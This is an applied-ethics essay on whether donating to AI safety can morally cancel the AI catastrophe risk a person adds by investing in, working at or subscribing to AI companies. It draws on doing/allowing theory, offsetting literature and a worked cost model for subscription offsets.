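# Doing harm, allowing harm, and whether donations to AI safety can cancel AI risk a person imposes

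## What it would mean for a donation to cancel AI risk

Moral offsetting means doing something good to make up for something bad. Its best-known form is the carbon offset, where an airline passenger pays for trees that will absorb as much carbon dioxide as her seat added to the air. Some people who help speed up artificial intelligence, as investors, employees or paying customers, also donate to AI safety in the hope of cancelling whatever danger they have added.

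Mara, a hypothetical investor, puts money into an AI company, which raises every living person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a billion. There are about 8.3 billion people, so she adds about eight expected deaths (the chance of a death multiplied by the number of people exposed to it). She then makes a donation that lowers everyone's chance by the same one in a billion. The example uses exact, invented figures to leave only the moral question. Nobody can measure the effect of one investment or donation this precisely, although a few people have tried to put a price on an AI offset.

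Eight expected deaths is an average. If the catastrophe would kill everyone at once, Mara's investment will almost certainly make no difference, but there is a one in a billion chance that it determines whether everyone dies. The average is still useful for comparison. *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by the philosophers John, Askell and Wilkinson, estimates that one passenger's emissions on a holiday flight from London to Thailand cause roughly a thousandth of an expected death. By that estimate, Mara's investment is equivalent in expected deaths to several thousand such flights.

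Investing in AI can be a form of capabilities work, which is work or money that makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner. This could endanger people because developers do not yet know how to ensure that a system far more capable than people will do what its developers want. A system with some other aim, or one in the hands of a malicious user, might do irreversible damage. Money that brings powerful systems sooner leaves less time for safety research and regulation, and it may also push rival companies to hurry. A safety donation is money given to reduce the chance of such a catastrophe through research, policy or advocacy. Informed people disagree widely about the size of the risk, with some putting the chance of a catastrophe on this scale well below one per cent and others well above ten. They also disagree about whether investing in AI raises the risk, since a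 careful company that stays ahead of careless ones might lower it. If Mara's investment adds no risk, she has nothing to cancel.

### Doing harm and allowing harm

Suppose that someone pushes a man who cannot swim into deep water, and he drowns. Suppose that another man who cannot swim has fallen in by accident, and he drowns because a bystander who could have pulled him out walks on. The person who pushed did harm, while the bystander allowed it. Either of them could have prevented a death, and the two deaths are equally bad. The doing/allowing distinction, as a moral view, is the view that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent an equal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* has a similar pair of drownings and a rough test to go with it, which is to ask whether the victim would have died if the agent had never existed. The man in the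 first drowning would have lived; the man who fell in would have drowned anyway. (The test gives wrong answers in some harder cases.)

One act can be harder to justify than another without being worse. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose argument is described in the encyclopedia entry, compares the police with ordinary citizens. The police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter a home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. In the same way, an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to save may be equally bad. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore affects how good a reason Mara needs before she invests, but we can't infer from it how bad she would be if she had no reason.

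The distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the one between intending and merely foreseeing it, though the two are easy to confuse. A driver who runs someone over without noticing kills without intending to. A man who lets a child drown so that he can inherit the child's fortune intends a death that he only allows. Mara wants a return on her money and foresees a little extra danger as a side effect. She intends nobody's death, but that doesn't settle whether she does harm.

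A low probability of harm also does not turn doing harm into allowing it. If a poisoner's dose might have failed but the victim dies of it, the poisoner has still killed the victim. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, applies the distinction to risk using two cases. In one, an agent pushes a boulder down a hill, and with probability *p* it rolls to the left and crushes somebody. In the other, the boulder is already rolling, with the same probability *p* of crushing somebody, and the agent could stop it but does not. Unruh finds it plausible that the reason against pushing is stronger than the reason against standing by at any value of *p*, including *p* = 1, where the death is certain.

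For each person Mara endangers, *p* is one in a billion, so the risk to any one person is a very weak reason against her investment. But Unruh notes that the expected harm grows with the number of people at risk, and Mara puts everybody at risk.

### Constraints

A constraint morally forbids an act even when the act would lead to a better outcome. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. Killing him would leave four more people alive, but nearly everyone thinks she may not do it. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that constraints in this sense do not arise from special relationships, such as that of a parent to a child. The surgeon owes it to any stranger not to kill him. Philosophers who accept constraints are called deontologists. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, and the simplest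 form of their theory does not allow for constraints.

Some deontologists hold that violating a constraint is never permissible. Many others allow it when enough is at stake. Unruh describes a moderate deontologist who thinks it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five lives, but permissible to do so to save a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls this view threshold deontology. Its best-known difficulty is where to put the threshold, since it is hard to explain why a thousand lives are enough when nine hundred are not.

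A threshold probably does not help Mara, even though few stakes are higher than an AI catastrophe. It excuses somebody who has to do harm to prevent something far worse, and Mara can give to AI safety without investing in AI. Even if the profits on her shares were her only source of money for the gift, the gift would have to prevent much more harm than the investment threatens, and it prevents exactly as much.

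### What the gift might cancel

Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* gives the fullest account of what an offset could achieve. It describes a man called Jeff who used to avoid meat for the sake of animals. Jeff works out that an extra $200 to animal charities would prevent as much harm as a year of eating meat would cause. He would rather pay than keep avoiding meat, so he eats meat and donates the $200. Foerster distinguishes two things the payment might do.

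Jeff's good act might offset the *wrongness* of eating meat, so that the bad act alone would be wrong but doing both is permissible. Or it might offset his *blameworthiness*, so that the bad act alone would make him a morally worse person than if he had done neither, but doing both would not. Mara's gift would offset wrongness if it made her investment not wrong. It would offset blame if the investment stayed wrong but she was no more blameworthy than if she had left her money in the bank.

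Foerster argues that people can offset blame, even if they can never offset wrongness, as long as they give for the right sort of reason. He draws on Julia Markovits's theory that an act earns praise to the extent that the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. A safety donation is good because it protects people. If Mara gives only to keep her own moral record clean, she earns no praise to set against the blame. If she gives because she does not want to leave the world more dangerous than she found it, she is presumably moved at least in part by concern for the people in it, so she earns some praise. When motives are mixed, the good act has to be bigger. Foerster's example is donating a kidney to a stranger, which is so good that even a twentieth of the usual praise might outweigh the blame for eating meat.

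The main question is still whether Mara would act wrongly. She wants to know this before she invests, and the people whose risk of death she would raise have at least as much interest in the answer. It would be little comfort to them to hear that her character will be no worse on balance.

Foerster also limits what counts as moral offsetting. One requirement, which matters a good deal for AI, is that the bad act must still be harmful when the agent also does the good one. A parent who leaves a child at football practice and never comes back does something wrong. If the parent collects her later, nobody has been harmed, so it would be silly to call the collecting a moral offset. Foerster also requires that the agent could have done the good act without the bad one, and that she did the good act in order to offset the bad one. Mara plainly meets these last two requirements.

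It is much less clear whether she meets the requirement of harm. If her gift returns everyone's chance of death to its earlier level before anyone has died, she seems similar to the parent who comes back for the child. If it only protects people from dangers that others have created, the risk she added remains. John and colleagues use a wider definition that covers her in both cases. They define an offset as a separate act that does at least as much good as the harmful act does harm, and that the agent performs in order to make the harmful act permissible.

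### Why a sum of zero is not enough

Mara has four options, and her invented figures give each of them a total.

| What Mara does | Change in each person's chance of death | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Neither invests nor gives | 0 | 0 |
| Invests only | +1 in a billion | +8.3 |
| Invests and gives | 0 | 0 |
| Gives only | −1 in a billion | −8.3 |

Askell's *Can we offset immorality?* compares four options like those in the table, for someone who is thinking of eating a steak and giving to an animal charity. If it is permissible for her to do neither, and the world is at least as good when she does both, then someone who judges acts by the harm they do has a case for saying that she may do both. In Mara's case, the argument is that investing and giving (the third row) is no worse than doing neither (the first row). The main objection Askell expects is that giving without investing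 (the fourth row) is better than either, so Mara ought to do that. Askell replies that a rule of always taking the best option would equally condemn doing neither, so it does not make the first row any more permissible than the third. The fourth row may also be irrelevant, because someone who gives only to offset would not have given if she had not invested. Askell also thinks that anyone who judges acts by the harm they do should worry that the argument has no obvious stopping point, since somebody rich enough could use it to excuse theft or torture.

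John and colleagues give an example of this sort. Marvin, who enjoys arson, kills a family of six by burning down their house. He then gives a large sum to an organisation that makes new buildings in poor countries safer from fire, which prevents at least as many similar deaths. His overall effect is neutral or better, but he has obviously acted wrongly.

Yet a total of zero can also be innocent. In another of their examples, a man called Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot and catches it before it lands. Had the brick broken her foot, he could have compensated her by paying her hospital bills. He could also have given to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which would spare other people a similar injury, or to a children's charity, which would help different people in a different way. Marvin's gift is like the one to the bricklayers' charity. Mara's could be like that too, or it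 could be more like catching the brick. The figures in the table are the same in both cases because they show only how much risk she adds and how much she removes, not whether the risk she removes is the risk she added.

The table also assumes that a death Mara causes counts the same as a death she fails to prevent. Someone who accepts the doing/allowing distinction will not accept this, and Foerster points out that even someone who believes in offsetting need not. Suppose the reason against doing harm is three times as strong as the reason to prevent an equal harm. Mara's investment then weighs 3 × 8.3, or 24.9, against her, and her gift weighs only 8.3 in her favour. She could then make up the difference with a gift that removes three times as much risk. If she is instead under a constraint like the surgeon's, a bigger gift may not help her at all.

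There are four main positions on a case like Mara's. The first, netting, is that only the net change in risk counts, so Mara has done nothing wrong because her net change is zero. The second is that preventing harm never makes up for doing it, so her gift leaves the investment as wrong as it was. The third, which is narrower than netting, is that a gift cancels added risk when it lowers the same risk to the same people in time. Byrne defends a similar position for certain kinds of risk in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*. The fourth is that the people Mara exposed to danger without their consent keep a complaint against her, whatever she gives.

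## The view that only the net change in risk matters

Suppose that Rosa, a bus driver in Lima and one of the 8.3 billion people in Mara's example, already has a 2 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. After Mara has invested and donated, Rosa's chance is still 2 per cent, the same as if Mara had done nothing. Rosa has every reason to care how likely she is to die, but it is hard to see why she should also care whose money raised or lowered that chance.

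The case for netting is stronger if Mara gives more. Suppose her gift lowers everyone's risk by two in a billion, so that Rosa ends up slightly safer than if Mara had neither invested nor given. If Mara could only do both or neither, Rosa would want her to do both, and so would everyone else. A moral rule against doing both would leave the people it is meant to protect in more danger.

Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, divides the same argument about greenhouse gases into an empirical claim, that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and a moral claim, that the net result is what matters. Baras rejects both. The empirical claim is true by stipulation in Mara's case, but a real investor would have to show that it is true, and matching totals might not be enough. An offset often takes effect some time after the harmful act, and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets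 and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, suggests that the delay itself can increase the risk.

John and colleagues argue against the version of the moral claim that looks only at each person's prospects. In their example, a mercenary named Carolina fires several rounds almost straight up, so that they will come down half a minute later on a crowd of civilians. She then has a change of heart and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She can't tell who will put it on, but it lowers each civilian's chance of death by as much as her bullets raised it. Nobody in the crowd has worse prospects than before she fired, but Carolina has still plainly acted wrongly. John and colleagues add that she would act just as wrongly if the crowd were ten billion people.

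A supporter of netting can answer that Carolina should have thrown the vest without firing. That is true, but Mara could also have donated without investing. If having a better option makes what Carolina did wrong, it may make what Mara did wrong too.

### Matching a subscription with a gift

People who have tried to offset AI risk have not had figures as exact as Mara's. Ladish (2023), in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, announced that he would spend $480 over two years on OpenAI's chatbot and give the same amount to AI safety. Half would go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and half to GovAI, which works on AI regulation. He thought OpenAI was reckless, but he also thought that people who worry about AI would put themselves at a disadvantage if they refused to use its tools.

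Ladish had no principled reason for giving a dollar for each dollar spent. It was an obvious figure for other people to copy, and he doubted that a rough calculation of the harm would produce a more useful one. He defended offsets partly on the grounds that a public gift shows the giver cares enough to pay, which might help people act together on a problem none of them can solve alone.

Equal sums of money need not have equal effects on risk. A commenter called TheoC thought that a dollar to OpenAI would do more harm than a dollar to safety research would do good, because safety research lacked ideas and talented people more than money. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI wrote that his own organisation did need money, since it had not yet secured enough to keep operating at its current size for the next couple of years.

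Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought TheoC was exaggerating. He argued that ChatGPT had so many customers that one more made a negligible difference, and that tracking such small harms caused more stress than it was worth. TheoC replied that a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. Nanda agreed in principle, but pointed out that the size of the catastrophe also multiplies the good Ladish does in his job reducing AI risk. If the danger is ten times greater than Ladish supposed, the harm from his subscription and the good from his work both increase tenfold.

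If only the sum matters, Nanda's point is hard to dispute. Ladish's work had presumably offset his subscription many times over, so he didn't need to make a special gift. The net view leaves open which of a person's good acts belong in the sum, and whether work he would have done anyway should count. The social defence still holds, since a public gift could influence others, although another commenter, Peter Hartree, said his first reaction would be that the giver had lost sight of more important things.

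### Employees who offset their own work

The sums are larger for someone who works at an AI company. On LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers use, an OpenAI employee proposed that safety staff pledge to do no capabilities work. Someone replied with a different pledge, under which employees would donate to AI safety to offset some of the risk their work adds.

Nobody could say with confidence how much employees should give. One participant guessed about 100 per cent of salary on average, with wide variation. This participant thought that a unit of safety progress does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities progress does harm, but that safety progress is so hard to buy that an employee would have to donate most of her pay. Another participant suggested 10 per cent, estimating that companies spend roughly a thousand times as much on capabilities as on safety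 and that the ratio would fall to ten to one if every employee pledged that share. This calculation holds only if salaries make up nearly all of the companies' spending, but much of it goes on computing power.

Some participants objected to the whole idea, and one asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder. Others raised problems that ought to worry even those who accept netting. An employee who gives to causes she believes in has a new reason to keep earning, and so to do whatever the company asks of her. The offset might then add to the harm it is meant to cancel. One participant thought a pledge would help people resist pressure at work only if they got rid of nearly everything they earned above $100,000, for example by giving it to an ineffective charity chosen at random.

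Employees who took their jobs to make AI safer face another difficulty. Suppose one of them is wrong about what makes AI safer, and her research speeds up the development of dangerous systems. She will probably choose her donations by the same mistaken judgement, so her donations will add to the harm instead of cancelling it. To guard against this, she would have to fund something that does good even if her view of AI safety is wrong, such as the work of people who disagree with her.

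### The price of cancelling one dollar

In October 2025 Michael Dickens published a model of what it would cost to offset a subscription to a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude. In his model, each dollar a customer pays an AI company raises the company's valuation by several dollars, because investors value a company partly by its revenue. The higher valuation lets the company raise more money from investors, which it then spends. Dickens calculates this extra spending as a share of all spending by the leading AI companies. He then estimates what it would cost to cancel all the danger those companies create, and assigns the customer the same share of that cost.

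In symbols, the gift needed for each dollar of revenue is *m* × *f* × *C* / *S*.

- *m* is the rise in valuation for each extra dollar of revenue. Dickens's central figure is 7, which is typical of start-ups, but investors had recently valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue.
- *f* is the fraction of its valuation that a company raises and spends, which he puts at between 5 and 20 per cent.
- *S* is the total spending of the leading AI companies in 2026, which he puts at $66 billion.
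- *C* is the cost of cancelling all the danger. He assumes that safety organisations spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, so *C* lies between $300 million and $10 billion.

Dickens calculates *S* from the money companies raised in 2025: $40 billion for OpenAI, $13 billion for Anthropic and perhaps $10 billion for xAI. He assumes that these three account for half of all spending and that the money will last 18 months. On those assumptions *S* should be $84 billion, not $66 billion, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in *C*, which he says he has no clue about.

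At the low end, a dollar of revenue adds $7 to the valuation, and the company raises and spends 5 per cent of that, or 35 cents. Multiplying 35 cents by $300 million and dividing by $66 billion gives the amount the customer owes, about a sixth of a cent. At the high end, the dollar adds $36 to the valuation and $7.20 to spending, and the customer owes $1.09.

| | *m* | *f* | *C* | Gift per dollar of revenue |
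|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 5% | $300 million | $0.002 |
| Middle | 7 | 10% | $2 billion | $0.02 |
| High | 36 | 20% | $10 billion | $1.09 |

The highest figure in the table is almost 700 times the lowest. Dickens's program combines the possible values of each input and reports a median gift of $0.06 and a mean of $0.87. A few very large results raise the mean but not the median. For example, if nine of ten equally likely results were $0.06 and the tenth were $8.16, the median would be $0.06 and the mean $0.87. Because his mean is so close to the highest figure in the table, his program must give some weight to results well above that figure.

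Dickens treats the mean as the answer, and rounds it up to a dollar for every dollar he spends on Claude, or $240 a year. But someone who wants to cancel expected deaths should probably give less than the mean. Suppose that a fee adds a fixed amount of risk, and that the gift needed to cancel it is equally likely to be 10 cents or $10. The mean of those two costs is $5.05. If 10 cents is right, a donated dollar removes ten times the risk that the fee added. If $10 is right, it removes a tenth of it. On average a donated dollar removes 5.05 times the added risk, so a gift of about 20 cents is enough to bring the expected risk back to where it was. The mean cost depends mostly on the cases in which donations barely work, while the expected benefit depends mostly on the cases in which they work well. (This applies only to doubts about how much good a donation does. Where the doubt is about how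 much harm the fee does, the mean is the right figure.)

The model also leaves out the dollar itself, which the company can also spend. Including it would nearly quadruple the low estimate, though much of a subscription pays for the computing power that serves the customer. The calculation is simpler for Mara if she buys new shares, because her money goes straight to the company. She owes *C* / *S* for every dollar she invests, which is between half a cent and 15 cents. She owes less if the company would have found another investor without her.

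A commenter on *Jacob Watts's Quick takes* gave a lower figure than Dickens's mean. The commenter thought that $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, would more than offset a $20-a-month subscription. That is about four cents per dollar. The commenter had not worked out the reasoning but, when asked, suggested assuming that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels the same percentage increase in capabilities spending. If safety organisations spend $100 million a year and AI companies spend $66 billion, an offset under this rule costs about 0.15 cents per dollar. Oddly, the rule makes offsets cheaper as everyone else spends less on safety.

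### Dickens's figures in 2026

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, with annual revenue of $14 billion. The valuation was about 27 times revenue, much nearer to Dickens's high figure than to his central one, and the company raised about 8 per cent of its valuation, within his range. Multiplying the two ratios gives $2.14 of new spending for each dollar of revenue. With his figures for *C* and *S*, the gift comes to between 1 cent and 32 cents. This assumes an extra dollar of revenue attracts as much investment as the average dollar, and nobody knows whether it does.

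Spending has outgrown his estimate. That one round was worth almost half of the $66 billion he expected the whole industry to spend in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, although far from all of it is for building the most powerful systems. In Dickens's formula, a tenfold rise in *S* makes an offset ten times cheaper, because each customer then has a smaller share of the responsibility. That would be right only if the total danger stayed the same. If companies that spend ten times as much create more danger, *C* has to rise too, but Dickens ties *C* to the budgets of safety organisations.

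Those budgets may also be about to change. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), by Manifund, which funds AI safety projects, says that everyone expects a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to flow into AI safety soon. A post summarized on another Manifund page puts the windfall at more than $37 billion. Donors might spend much of that on other causes. But if a third of it went to AI safety in one year, it would exceed the $10 billion that Dickens's highest estimate requires, and his model would imply that all the danger from AI companies had been cancelled, which hardly anyone would believe. Manifund also says that good opportunities are scarce, much as TheoC said of safety research in 2023. If so, another dollar from a small donor may remove less risk than it did when Dickens wrote.

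### Whether funding AI raises the risk at all

All these calculations assume that money for AI companies makes a catastrophe more likely. Some people think this depends on the company. They argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better for careful developers to build it first. They add that a careful leading company can study the most advanced systems and may set standards that others have to follow. If this is true of Anthropic, a Claude subscription needs no offset and might even offset other risks.

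An early draft of Dickens's post allowed that paying an AI company might do some good if the company spent part of the money on safety research. He later decided that this was almost certainly wrong, because the money speeds up AI and he saw no strong reason to expect more revenue to mean more safety research overall. He was not confident, though, that speeding up Anthropic would be bad. Longterm Wiki calls Anthropic's net effect contested. The effect is clearly positive in the wiki's optimistic scenarios, but the pessimistic ones suggest that the company does net harm by accelerating a race.

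Others think that developing AI faster is better, or at least not worse, no matter who builds it. One OpenAI employee, who feels good about accelerating capabilities, has written that dangerous superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds that it will kill or disempower people in the next few decades are tiny. Another argument is that if powerful AI is still a long way off, speeding it up might be worth the risk, because it could then arrive in time to protect people from engineered diseases.

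There is a similar dispute about donations. In a thread on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, one participant argued that calling for more technical safety research does harm, because the research also makes AI more capable. Another disagreed but thought the matter very complicated. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers. Its developers presented it as a safety technique, but critics say it sped up the AI race by making chatbots more useful. Donating to research of that kind could add to the risk that Mara wants to cancel, while donating to a campaign for slower development probably wouldn't, unless slower development turned out to be more dangerous.

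In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry-wide agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace of progress was a problem and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down. The same month, according to NDTV, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone.

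These statements are some evidence that the industry is moving dangerously fast, especially because they come from people who profit from its speed. They are weaker evidence that funding any one company adds to the danger. Amodei can consistently hold that all the companies should slow down together and that, until they do, the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders.

Someone who nets expected risk can quantify doubts of this kind. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her investment raises everyone's risk by one in a billion, and a 40 per cent chance that it lowers it by the same amount. The expected increase is only 0.2 in a billion, so a fifth of her original gift is enough to cancel it. But if the investment does raise the risk, that smaller gift leaves four fifths of the increase in place. Mara also stands to profit from the investment, which gives her a motive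 to believe the optimistic arguments. By this method, an investor who was certain that her company made the world safer would owe nothing, even if she was wrong.

### The option of giving without investing

John and colleagues argue that most consequentialists should reject netting, even though consequentialists judge acts by their results and so all seem bound to accept it. Many consequentialists are maximisers, who think that an act is permissible only if no available alternative has better expected results. Mara can donate without investing. Whatever she gives, investing as well adds 8.3 expected deaths, so maximisers should judge the investment wrong whether or not she donates.

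As Askell pointed out, a maximiser must also condemn Mara if she neither invests nor gives. A more lenient consequentialist, called a satisficer, permits any act whose results are good enough. John and colleagues reply that "good enough" can't mean a fixed level of goodness for the whole world, because a satisficer would then permit Marvin to burn down an occupied house in a world happy enough to stay above that level. The standard must therefore be relative to the options available. But the investment adds 8.3 expected deaths whether or not Mara gives, so if that is too much without the gift, it is also too much with it.

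This last step assumes that a satisficer judges the investment by itself, with the gift held fixed. A supporter of netting would judge them together. The best Mara can do is to give without investing, which lowers expected deaths by 8.3. Doing neither or doing both falls short of that by 8.3, and investing without giving falls short by 16.6. A satisficer who tolerates a shortfall of ten will therefore forbid Mara only to invest without giving, as netting implies. Judging the acts separately doesn't help John and colleagues much either. Investing and failing to give each result in 8.3 more expected deaths than the alternative. Condemning only the investment requires holding that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which consequentialists generally deny.

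John and colleagues' objection therefore works against maximisers but not against every satisficer. Even for maximisers, it has two exceptions.

#### When the harmful act pays for the gift

If Mara can afford the donation only because she invested, then giving without investing is not one of her options. John and colleagues give the example of a business trip that emits carbon but earns the traveller a lot of money. They think such cases are uncommon and doubt that these are really offsets, since the traveller is choosing the lesser evil.

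Such cases may be more common in AI. Some wealthy donors invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. One has defended this by arguing that well-known founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so his investment hardly speeds them up, while his giving grows with his wealth. He added that the shares do best if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs the money.

The exception is narrower than it looks, because most investors could have made money another way. Suppose Mara puts $100,000 into AI shares, which grow to $300,000, while the same money in an ordinary fund would have grown to $150,000. If she donates $40,000, she could have given the same amount from the ordinary fund's gains without adding any risk. The AI shares make a difference only if she gives more than she could have otherwise. A similar point applies to an employee who donates part of her AI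 company salary but could have earned nearly as much at a bank.

#### When the agent would not otherwise give

The other exception depends on a theory called actualism, which holds that people should choose by what they would in fact do later, including anything they would do wrongly. Suppose Mara knows she is too mean to give to AI safety unless she feels guilty about an investment. If she invests, guilt will make her give enough to cancel the added risk, so everyone's risk will be the same as if she had neither invested nor given. Under actualism the investment is permissible, because its full consequences are no worse than those of not investing. For the same reason, actualism also lets her cancel the harm with an entirely different good deed, as long as the investment causes her to do it.

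John and colleagues accept this but think it would seldom excuse anyone, because the agent has to be nearly certain that she would not otherwise give, and it has to be impossible for her to give now. Mara fails the second condition, since she can donate in a few minutes. A more general worry is that people benefit from their faults under actualism, since a generous investor who would have given anyway gets no such permission. People who want to invest can also easily deceive themselves into believing that they would never give otherwise.

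### Giving where it does the most good

A donor who cares only about results may see no reason to link her gifts to the harm she has done. In 2016 Claire Zabel argued against offsetting by members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. In her example, someone who buys milk from a badly treated cow could help that cow, or give to a charity for cows, for farm animals or for whatever does the most good per dollar. Zabel thought the choice between these was arbitrary unless the aim was to do the most good. She also worried that people who focus on their own harms would overlook suffering that nobody caused.

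In reply, a commenter pointed out that few people give away everything they can. If someone offsets with money she would otherwise have spent on ice cream, the offset takes nothing from a better charity. Ladish took a similar view of his own gift. He thought Zabel's kind of argument was fairly good, but that an offset could still be worth making as a public signal. For donors who already believe that AI safety is the best use of their money, the dispute hardly matters, because the most effective gift and the offset may go to the same organisation. They would still have to decide when to stop giving, because an offset is complete once the net change in risk is zero, while the aim of doing the most good sets no such limit.

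In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson compares offsetting carbon emissions with donating to a health charity. Offsetting the lifetime emissions of an average American costs up to $6,000 and saves between six months and seven years of life in total, spread over billions of people. Giving $6,000 to the Malaria Consortium saves one or two lives, mostly those of young children, who gain more than 57 years each. The donation therefore does at least eight times as much good as offsetting. Stefánsson concludes that people who have emitted carbon have a stronger reason to give to the charity than to offset.

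According to Stefánsson's source for the malaria figures, saving a life costs $3,000 to $5,000, so Mara could prevent 8.3 deaths for about $25,000 to $42,000. If only expected deaths count, this would cancel her investment even if she gave nothing to AI safety. Rosa would be no safer, since the people who benefited would mostly be children in sub-Saharan Africa. A supporter of netting could reply that human extinction would be much worse than the deaths involved, because it would also prevent all future lives. Mara would then have to give more to malaria prevention, but her donations could still cancel her investment.

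The philosopher John Broome thinks that someone who has emitted carbon should offset it even though the money would do more good elsewhere. He holds that emitting harms people and is therefore unjust unless one offsets it, and that "morality does not normally permit you to act unjustly" to do greater good. He distinguishes a duty of goodness, which is a duty to improve the world, from a duty of justice, which is owed to particular people. Giving to any sufficiently effective charity can fulfil a duty of goodness, but someone who has harmed one person cannot fulfil a duty of justice by helping another.

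Stefánsson accepts the distinction and uses it to argue against Broome. If the duty not to harm is owed to particular people, then a carbon offset satisfies it only if it protects the same people whom the emissions would have harmed, which it very rarely does. He imagines an exception in which a driver about to take a Sunday drive pays a neighbour with a similar car to cancel the same drive at the same hour. Otherwise, an offset mostly benefits other people, and a malaria charity does more good. He allows that an offset that left nobody facing a greater risk might satisfy some weak duty to each person, but since the risk to any one person is tiny, he thinks the greater good that the malaria charity does outweighs that duty.

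## The view that preventing harm does not make up for doing harm

Netting gives the same weight to the 8.3 expected deaths Mara adds and the 8.3 she removes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Frances Kamm's in which equal numbers of deaths do not have equal weight. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a side track, where it would kill five others. She plainly ought to leave the trolley alone, because if she turned it she would have killed five people, even though her net effect on the number of deaths would be zero. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, she could permissibly do either.

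People who hold that preventing harm never makes up for doing harm see Mara in much the same way. They have to explain why the source of a threat matters when the number of deaths stays the same.

### Why harming might be harder to justify than not helping

Foot (1967) based her explanation on two sorts of duty in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. A negative duty requires someone not to injure another person's interests, and a positive duty requires her to do something on that person's behalf, according to definitions reproduced in a worksheet on the paper (Women in Parenthesis, 2020).

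Foot compared a judge with a trolley driver. The judge can prevent a riot that would kill five people, but only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The driver's trolley is heading for five people, and he can steer it onto a track where it will kill one. Foot thought the driver may steer towards the one but that the judge must not kill the innocent man. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he has only negative duties, which are duties not to harm, and should do as little damage as he can. The judge has a negative duty to the innocent man and a positive duty to help the five, and Foot held that negative duties are generally stronger.

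The strength of a duty matters when it conflicts with another, as the judge's duties do. Mara's duties don't conflict, because she can give without investing. Her gift may do much more than her positive duties require, but it doesn't fulfil her negative duty to refrain from endangering people.

Warren Quinn tried to explain why negative duties should be stronger than positive duties. He imagined a morality in which people may kill a man trapped on a road whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose. The man's wishes would make no difference, because the balance of gains and losses would decide every case. His body, Quinn wrote, would seem "to belong to the human community". Quinn argued that the man's body is his own only if his refusal sometimes prevails even when other people's needs are greater.

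Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's argument supports giving people some rights that hold even when violating them would do more good overall, but doesn't show why these should be rights against harm in particular. A morality that gave people the final say over the upper half of their bodies, but let the lower half be used for the common good, would also give them some authority.

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tried to fill the gap. Woollard describes two cases in which a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In the first, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think he may drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking Bob's road, and he can clear the way only by pushing it down a slope, where it will kill Victor. Most people think he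 may not push it, although both lives are at stake in each case.

On Woollard's explanation, something belongs to a person only if her needs count for more than other people's in deciding what happens to it. This requires that other people not damage it without her consent, and that she be free to refuse them the use of it even when they need it. The bar on doing harm provides the first protection, and the permission to allow harm provides the second. Without both, Victor's body would be available to Bob, and Bob's car and body would be available to Victor. People with authority over only the upper half of their bodies would still be exposed in both ways.

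This account fits Mara's situation well if speeding up AI counts as doing harm. Her investment intrudes on Rosa's life, which belongs to Rosa, while a duty to donate would intrude on Mara's own money. Mara may therefore be free to keep her money, but donating it wouldn't give her authority over Rosa's safety.

Woollard allows some exceptions to this protection. People may speak near each other even though their voices make other people's eardrums vibrate, and a council may dig up a garden to repair the pipes. The exceptions need a good reason, and there can't be too many of them, or nothing would belong to anyone. A one-in-a-billion risk, taken by itself, looks more like the vibrating eardrums than the boulder. If so, Mara's investment was permissible all along and she has nothing to offset. Anyone who thinks the investment was wrong has to count the risk to everyone else she endangers too.

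### Kagan's challenge

Shelly Kagan doubts that anyone can define the doing/allowing distinction in a way that both fits our judgements about cases and picks out something morally important. The rough test that fitted the two drownings fails in one of his cases. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses, and the younger brother starves. If the king had never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test implies that the king killed his brother, when he only let him starve.

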